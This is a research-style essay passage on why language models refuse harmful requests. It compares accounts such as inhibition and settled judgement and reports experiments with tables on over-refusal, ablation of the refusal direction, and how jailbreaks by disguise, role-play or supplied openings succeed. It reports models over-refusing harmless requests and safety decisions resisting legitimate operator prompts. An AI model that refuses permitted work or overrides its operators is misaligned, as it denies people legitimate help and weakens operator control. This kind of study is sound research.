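In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts two people who turn down a pleasure they ought to refuse. The continent person wants it badly and resists, while the temperate person does not want it, because their desires already agree with their judgement. The temperate person still enjoys the right things to the right degree, and Aristotle treats taking too little pleasure in things as a separate fault.

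If trained refusal is inhibition, a refusing model resembles the continent person, who resists a contrary urge. It might instead resemble the temperate person, with a settled disposition against helping to cause harm and no strong tendency to comply. The two kinds of model would behave alike as long as they kept refusing. A temperate model should also be good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because it would be responding to the harm itself. A model that refuses a question about photography because it contains the word "shoot" is following a crude habit instead of judging whether the request is harmful.

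Kim and Kim's main experiment suggests that training can produce better judgement of this kind. They trained four base models on general instructions and 256 harmful requests. In some versions of the training data, each reply to a harmful request had a stock refusal followed by reasons. In others, it had only the reasons, or the reasons after a neutral opening that thanked the user for asking. Each table cell gives the results on two sets of test requests.

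| Base model | Replies used in safety training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests that sound harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal statement and reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neutral opening and reasons | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusal statement and reasons | 1% and 0% | 49% and 55% |
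| Mistral 7B | Reasons only | 4% and 6% | 75% and 77% |

Training on reasons alone greatly reduced over-refusal but made the models slightly less safe on direct requests. On four tests that included disguised harmful requests, it did about as well as training with refusal statements. Reasons that named the specific act and what was wrong with it reduced over-refusal more than vague ones, as we would expect if the models were learning what makes a request harmful.

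But the neutral opening brought back most of the over-refusal, even though its wording had nothing to do with refusing. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from starting every reply to a harmful request with the same words, which gives the model an easy pattern to learn. Removing that pattern may improve a model's judgement without changing anything we could call its values.

Another of Kim and Kim's results supports this. They put example replies in the prompt of a Llama base model without changing its weights. The model answered 81% and 84% of the harmless requests that sound harmful when its two safety examples gave only reasons, but 52% and 65% when those examples also included a refusal statement. A settled disposition would have to be in the weights, so the same benefit can evidently appear without one.

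These experiments also don't rule out that the models had a tendency to comply. Kim and Kim measured which requests the models answered, how certain the models were about the first word, and which words influenced them. They did not measure how strong the tendency to give a harmful answer was when a model declined, so a model trained on reasons could still be suppressing that tendency.

Some trained behaviour persists, which also fits the idea of a settled disposition. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that particular safety decisions can resist a system prompt from a legitimate operator, such as a business using the model in its own product. Further training did not consistently reduce this resistance, and in some conditions increased it. But the paper studied only the models' behaviour, and persistent behaviour could also reflect a habit.

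Other evidence counts against settled judgement. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the models readily gave harmful answers. This is not decisive, since a temperate person also knows how to do things they don't want to do. Failure under persuasion is stronger evidence, because a settled disposition should not give way when a user claims a close personal tie. The less sycophantic models that Wang and colleagues trained also did not reliably refuse more, so refusal seems only loosely connected to at least one broader trait.

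A temperate model's tendency to comply with a harmful request should be weak from the start. The model should comply only when it misjudges the request as harmless, so its harmfulness signal should be weak when refusal fails.

### Which predictions separate them?

Different explanations may be right about different failures. A well-disguised request may get through because the model misses the harm, while a supplied opening works mainly because the model continues it. Role-play seems to combine several causes, since the persona, scenario and instructions each contribute and their effects depend on one another. An average success rate across many kinds of attack would hide these differences, so researchers could learn more by making the four comparisons in the table separately for each kind. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

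| Explanation | Harmfulness signal when refusal fails | Effect of rewording a request without changing the harm | A refusal that has already begun | Tendency to comply while the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Strong | Small | Easier to abandon than a harmful answer | Starts strong, then falls |
| Failed recognition | Weak | Large if the new wording hides the harm | — | — |
| Learned triggers | — | Large | — | — |
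| Ordinary continuation | — | Small once the reply has begun | As hard to abandon as a harmful answer | Depends on how the reply began |
| Change of character | — | Small if the role stays the same | Easy to abandon if the model returns to another role | Weak in the assistant role, stronger in some others |
| Settled judgement | Weak | Small | Harder to abandon than a harmful answer | Weak from the start |
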